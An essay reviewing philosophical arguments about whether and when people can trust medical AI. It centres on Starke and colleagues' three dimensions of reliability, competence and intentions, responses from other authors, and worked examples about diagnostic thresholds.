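Durán and Jongsma think transparency can contribute to trust but cannot solve the problem of opacity by itself. Starke agrees, but considers their list too formulaic for a complicated system. He also cites Thomas Grote's criticism that the list omits information a doctor needs for an individual patient, such as an estimate of how uncertain the program's output is for that patient. Starke says his dimensions of reliability and competence can include such estimates.

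The third dimension adds more than this. The invented classifier could do well on Durán and Jongsma's first three kinds of evidence at either threshold. An expert might object to the lower one, but the list doesn't specifically include the seller's fees. Starke's three dimensions are also a list, though, with broader headings than Durán and Jongsma's four. They can accommodate almost anything a hospital might want to check, partly because they specify so little.

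### Is trust dangerous?

The second charge against trust in medical AI is that it is dangerous, and Starke sees "much merit" in the warning that talk of trust can coax people into accepting untrustworthy products. He follows the philosopher Onora O'Neill in concluding that the debate should centre on trustworthiness. In a response to Baier, O'Neill pointed out that people can trust without regard to whether the other party is trustworthy, and often suffer badly for it. Hallowell and colleagues quote her as saying that everybody's aim is "to trust the trustworthy, but not the untrustworthy".

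Distrust can also do harm, so refusing to trust AI isn't necessarily the safe choice. Starke and Ienca note that patients who distrust an accurate diagnostic tool may go without its help. In his thesis, Starke argues that doctors who shun machine learning for no good reason fail in their duty to benefit patients, and that doctors who rely on it too much may breach their duty not to harm them.

O'Neill's advice is harder for patients to follow than for hospitals, because patients cannot run a robustness analysis. Starke and Ienca suggest that patients may rely on formal criteria, such as approval by American or European regulators based on suitable randomised trials. This is sensible, and an example of the indirect trust that the article defends. But patients may learn little about intentions from it. A trial of the invented classifier at its original threshold would not show how the program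 performs at the new one, or how the hospital pays the seller.

Focusing on trustworthiness also leaves part of the sceptics' worry unanswered. A program can do well on all three dimensions and still miss a patient's cancer. The patient then needs to know who is accountable for the mistake, and none of the three dimensions covers that.

### Weighing the dimensions and setting a threshold

Neither Starke and Ienca's paper nor the closing discussion of Starke's thesis ranks the dimensions, nor do the passages that other authors quote from the article. Suppose a group of public hospitals offers a free alternative to the seller's classifier, with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 80%. It would find 85 cancers and raise 1,980 false alarms, both worse than the seller's program at its original threshold, but the group earns nothing from referrals. The three-part model helps a clinician see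 each program's advantages, but not choose between the programs.

Perhaps the hospital should give intentions more weight where it has less control, a rule that is compatible with the model but does not follow from it. If the hospital pays a flat fee, and its contract forbids the seller to move the threshold without permission, the seller's motives matter much less and the hospital should probably take the more accurate program. If the seller can change the threshold unnoticed, the free program looks much more attractive. Scoring each dimension and adding up the scores would not work, because competence is no advantage when a program serves the wrong aim.

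The model also doesn't determine where a clinician should set the threshold. If a missed cancer is *k* times as bad as a false alarm, the harm, measured in false alarms, is 10*k* + 1,485 at the original threshold and 5*k* + 2,970 at the seller's. These are equal when *k* is 297. A clinician who thinks a missed cancer is 100 times as bad should reject the update, while one who thinks it is 500 times as bad should accept it, even though the seller made the update to make money. The right *k* depends on the cancer, on whether the follow-up is a second scan or a biopsy, and on how patients feel about the risks of each.

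Patients, clinicians, managers and insurers may choose different values. *Between map and maze* (Piehl, Janssen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 82 publications on trust in healthcare AI and found that those discussing "appropriate" trust similarly leave open who decides what is appropriate. Starke and Ienca defend leaving particular cases to individual judgement. They say that medical ethics can offer a general framework, and cite Aristotle's view that almost anybody can fill in the details of a good outline. In the invented example, one of those details determines whether 1,490 more people are sent for tests.

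## How has the article been used, and did Starke's view change?

Hatherley argues against "Intentional machines" at length, while Hallowell and colleagues use its ideas to interpret their interviews. Others mention it in a single sentence. Starke has continued to write about trust in medical AI, but with less emphasis on the machine's intentions.

### Indirect trust in practice

Hallowell and colleagues asked about software that learns from photographs of people who already have a diagnosis, a technique called computational phenotyping. They invited 47 people and interviewed 20, mostly members of the Minerva Consortium, an international group that shares facial images for this research. Most of the 20 worked in genetics or data science. The interviews took place in March and April 2019, two years before Starke and his colleagues published their article, so the interviewees were not reacting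 to it.

They distinguished relational trust, which is trust in the people who use or develop the software, from epistemic trust, which is trust in the software itself or the knowledge it provides. The interviewees expected patients to accept the software's results because their doctor did. They expected doctors to come to trust it through experience, as one of them had come to trust a stethoscope over nearly 40 years. Another interviewee suggested running the software alongside existing tests until it had been shown to work. Many were suspicious of big technology companies, and one clinician avoided close involvement with companies so that families would not suspect a conflict of interest.

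One interviewee observed that people who distrust Facebook keep using it. Hallowell and colleagues conclude that people without a reasonable alternative may act as if they trust something when they do not. A hospital's use of a program is therefore poor evidence that its staff trust it.

Like Metzinger, Hallowell and colleagues worry that calling technology trustworthy is a category mistake. They leave that question open and use the article's idea of indirect trust to ask under what conditions people should trust medical AI. They apply the article's three dimensions to their interviews, interpreting "intentions" broadly to include developers' conflicts of interest, the system's transparency and how well the training data represent patients. They also report that, on the article's model, a system need not do equally well on all three dimensions for people to see it as trustworthy.

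But they don't accept the article's main conclusion. They think reliability, competence and good intentions give people grounds for confidence in a tool but are not enough to make it trustworthy, because diagnosis also involves treating patients as persons. They recommend "reliable or confidence-worthy" systems, which is close to Hatherley's "reliable AI".

This reason seems weak. A patient can trust a laboratory technician to analyse a blood sample without expecting the technician to comfort them. Software's inability to do all of a doctor's job doesn't show that people can't trust it to do part of that job. The study's evidence about patients is also second-hand, since it consists mainly of what clinicians and developers thought patients would feel.

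### Can anyone distrust a machine?

Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI*, mentions the article only once, in a list of accounts that extend trust beyond agents (beings capable of such things as goodwill and commitments). The article's use of the Berlin key fits that list, but its indirect trust depends on developers and regulators, who are agents.

Viehoff's argument still matters to Starke's side of the debate. Viehoff asks which concept of trust it would be best for people to have, rather than what "trust" means. Philosophers call this approach conceptual engineering. A good concept should distinguish trust from reliance, help explain why people cooperate, account for how people feel when trust fails, and make sense of distrust. He thinks that if everyone used and understood the same concept, neither a narrow one limited to agents nor a broader one would clearly be better.

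People may apply the broader concept of trust to machines while keeping expectations that suit only the narrow one, such as that whatever they trust can take the blame. This is the sceptics' main worry, and Viehoff takes it seriously. He replies that the narrow concept has a drawback that the debate has overlooked. If a machine is not the kind of thing people can trust, they cannot distrust it either, and can only decide not to rely on it.

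Distrust involves more than that. Nurses who distrust an alarm may still have to use it, but they will keep checking on the patient themselves. Viehoff also thinks people benefit from being able to feel and express anger towards technology that is hard to understand and imposed by large companies. He acknowledges that whether this benefit outweighs the risks is partly an empirical question.

A sceptic could answer that people should distrust the company instead. That answer works for a company that misleads its customers, but less well for the classifier that learned to detect a blue wall, because staff who discovered the problem might be very wary of that program while still trusting the developers' honesty, and even their next program. Viehoff's argument works better for distrust as wariness than for distrust as resentment, because a patient who angrily blames the software may never complain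 to the people who sold it, which is what the sceptics fear from talk of trust.

### From a theory of trust to misplaced trust

In their 2022 paper, Starke and Ienca started from cases where trust goes wrong instead of trying to develop the theory in "Intentional machines" further, because they doubted that AI ethics could settle long-standing disagreements about the nature of trust. As a working definition, they took trust in medical AI to be a user's disposition to give a system discretionary power over a medical task, based on an assessment of the system.

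They took the idea of discretion from Nickel. On his account, people can trust a machine without making it responsible for anything. As Viehoff explains, users think that the system itself ought to do its job, but they blame its designers if it fails. Nickel also argues that developers who invite trust take on a moral obligation to make sure the system meets the expectations they have encouraged.

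Hatherley objects that Nickel's definition of trust is too broad. We expect an automatic pencil sharpener to sharpen pencils, and in some sense it ought to, but that doesn't mean we trust it. This objection overlooks half of the definition, since nobody gives a pencil sharpener discretion over anything that matters. A smoke alarm would be a better counterexample. A sleeping family leaves it to the alarm to determine whether there is a fire, and their lives may depend on it being right. Nickel's definition probably implies that they trust the alarm. Many people would accept that, but it won't satisfy anyone who thinks trust in medical AI should be more like trust in a doctor.

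Starke and Ienca say they are following Nickel, but their definition omits his "ought" and instead requires an assessment of the system. They also point out that a user who checks every recommendation against current guidelines is not trusting the system, because the user has not handed over any judgement.

They then sort cases into eight combinations, based on whether the user trusts or distrusts the system, whether the system is trustworthy, and whether the user has a good reason.

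| The user | Better reason | Worse reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts a trustworthy system | Sound testing, or a regulator's approval | The system is convenient |
| Trusts an untrustworthy system | Its advice in one case matches expert judgement | Aggressive marketing |
| Distrusts a trustworthy system | It gives dangerous advice in one case | An antisemitic conspiracy theory about the company's head |
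| Distrusts an untrustworthy system | The developers trained it only on data from other populations | An unfounded belief that the company's head belongs to a secret cabal |

Starke and Ienca consider trust or distrust well placed in only two of the eight cases: trusting a properly tested system, and distrusting one whose training data exclude people like the patient.

Starke and Ienca object to the habit of trusting a system because it is convenient, even when the system is good and the patient gets good advice. Someone with this habit will sooner or later trust a bad system, perhaps with terrible results.

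Starke and Ienca compare the conspiracy-theory case with a patient who distrusts a good doctor because the doctor is Black. That patient loses good care and also wrongs the doctor, whereas nobody can wrong a program by distrusting it, at least for now. This is a significant concession from a defender of trust in machines, because it accepts a moral difference between distrusting a person and distrusting AI.

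The table also shows that intentions play little part in the 2022 paper. Starke and Ienca restate the three dimensions, but none of their eight cases depends on a sound judgement of what a system's developers wanted. The developers' aims come up only in connection with advertising and conspiracy theories. An obvious example of justified distrust would have been a company that adjusts its software to earn more from needless tests.

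### The 2025 expert panel

Starke next tried to define trust with a panel he led. *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* reports the panel's work, which began with a three-day workshop in Lausanne in September 2022. The 18 members came from philosophy, computer science, ethics, medicine, social science and public health, and 16 were based in Europe. They included Ferrario and Jongsma, who had both helped develop rival accounts of trust in medical AI.

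At the workshop, the members discussed what trust in AI means, chose five case studies and agreed on a framework for analysing them. The framework covers where a system operates, who is involved, what shapes people's view of it, what makes it trustworthy and what follows if people trust it. Smaller groups then wrote up the cases, and the whole panel compared them and commented on the results.

Two of the cases were the chest X-ray software and the Optum program that underestimated Black patients' needs. The other three were:

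- a system that warns intensive-care staff when a patient's circulation is likely to fail, which predicted 90% of such events in a test
- EPIWATCH, an Australian website that looks for early signs of disease outbreaks
- a robotic hand support for people who have had a stroke, which moves in response to their brain activity

The cases differ in whose trust matters. Patients in intensive care will probably never deal with the warning system, so the trust of doctors and nurses matters most. For the hand support it is mainly the patient's trust, and for EPIWATCH it may be that of officials or the general public.

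The panel defines trust as giving a system discretionary power over a specific task. This leaves out both Nickel's "ought" and the assessment that Starke and Ienca required. Taken alone, the definition seems too simple, because a hospital with no better option might hand a task to a program that its staff distrust, much as people who distrust Facebook keep their accounts. The panel adds that people trust because they anticipate some benefit, but the hospital may also anticipate a benefit without trusting the program to deliver it.

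Intentions still appear in some of the case studies, but not in this definition or among the framework's five themes. The panel says that people will have more reason to trust the hand support if its developers have no conflicts of interest. Of the Optum program, it says that hospitals and companies should introduce such systems to improve patients' health, not to increase profits by cutting costs. It also wants developers to be open about the values behind their design choices, so that patients and clinicians can compare those values with their own. This is very close to the article's third dimension, except that the panel looks for the relevant aims in companies and health systems rather than in the software.

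*Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* cites "Intentional machines" only in passing. Its panel could not have settled the dispute with the sceptics because, as its members acknowledge, the organisers recruited people who work on trust in medical AI and so tend to think the idea makes sense. The panel did not include patients, nurses or hospital administrators.

However, Starke still defends the article's argument in his thesis, and a definition that 18 people can accept need not include everything that one of them believes. He has also continued to write about trust. A list of his publications from FRIAS, a research institute in Freiburg, includes a 2025 piece with Ienca called "AI, neurotechnology and society – a question of trust". But in his later work he mostly takes for granted what he and his co-authors argued in 2021, that people can trust medical AI, and asks when they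 should.

### The debate in 2026

Piehl and colleagues cite the article twice in their review without discussing its argument, once for the idea that trust helps people act under uncertainty, and once for a contrast between trust, which a user grants, and reliability, which a system delivers. In the second citation, they leave out the article's distinctive claim that reliability is only one of three things that make a system trustworthy. They also complain that 66 of the 82 publications they reviewed neglect the social and institutional setting in which people come to trust a system, but they don't mention that Starke and his colleagues drew on Latour, who thought that people and objects act together in institutions.

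Piehl and colleagues object that Starke and Ienca's paper treats a system's trustworthiness as a fixed property, independent of how people assess it. They are partly right. A program trained on one population may deserve trust in one hospital and not in another, so trustworthiness depends on where and how people use it. But people's opinions of the program don't affect whether it misses tumours in the second hospital.

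Hanhart and Zohar pose a more serious challenge to indirect trust in *When the Algorithm Speaks First* (October 2026), which does not cite Starke's article. They argue that the proper objects of trust are the developers, regulators and hospitals behind a program, because these can make commitments and answer for breaking them. Doctors, they say, should rely on the program's output for an individual patient rather than trust it, and only as much as they can justify for that patient.

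So far, this resembles the article's indirect trust. But Starke and his colleagues extend trust from the people to the system. Hanhart and Zohar think the characteristic error of algorithmic diagnosis is to move, without noticing, from trusting those people to relying on a particular result. One of their examples is a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals had adopted it, but it missed 67% of patients with sepsis when outside researchers tested it.

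In Hanhart and Zohar's main example, IDx-DR, a program that checks photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes, clears a 58-year-old who has had diabetes for 15 years. American regulators have authorised the program, and the hospital has bought it. In its main trial, it detected the disease in 87.2% of patients who had it and correctly cleared 90.7% of those who did not. Hanhart and Zohar say that the doctor cannot tell from any of this whether to rely on the result for this patient.

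That goes too far. If the program performs as well in the clinic as in the trial, and 10% of the clinic's patients have the disease, about 1.5% of patients with a negative result will have it. If 30% of the clinic's patients have the disease, about 5.7% will. The doctor can therefore learn a good deal from the trial about the risk of relying on a negative result, if they know how common the disease is among similar patients. They can learn much less from it if the patient differs from the people in the trial or if the photograph is poor. In this example, the photograph is close to the lowest quality on which the developers validated the program. A doctor with good reason to trust the developers and the regulator would still have to look at the photograph.
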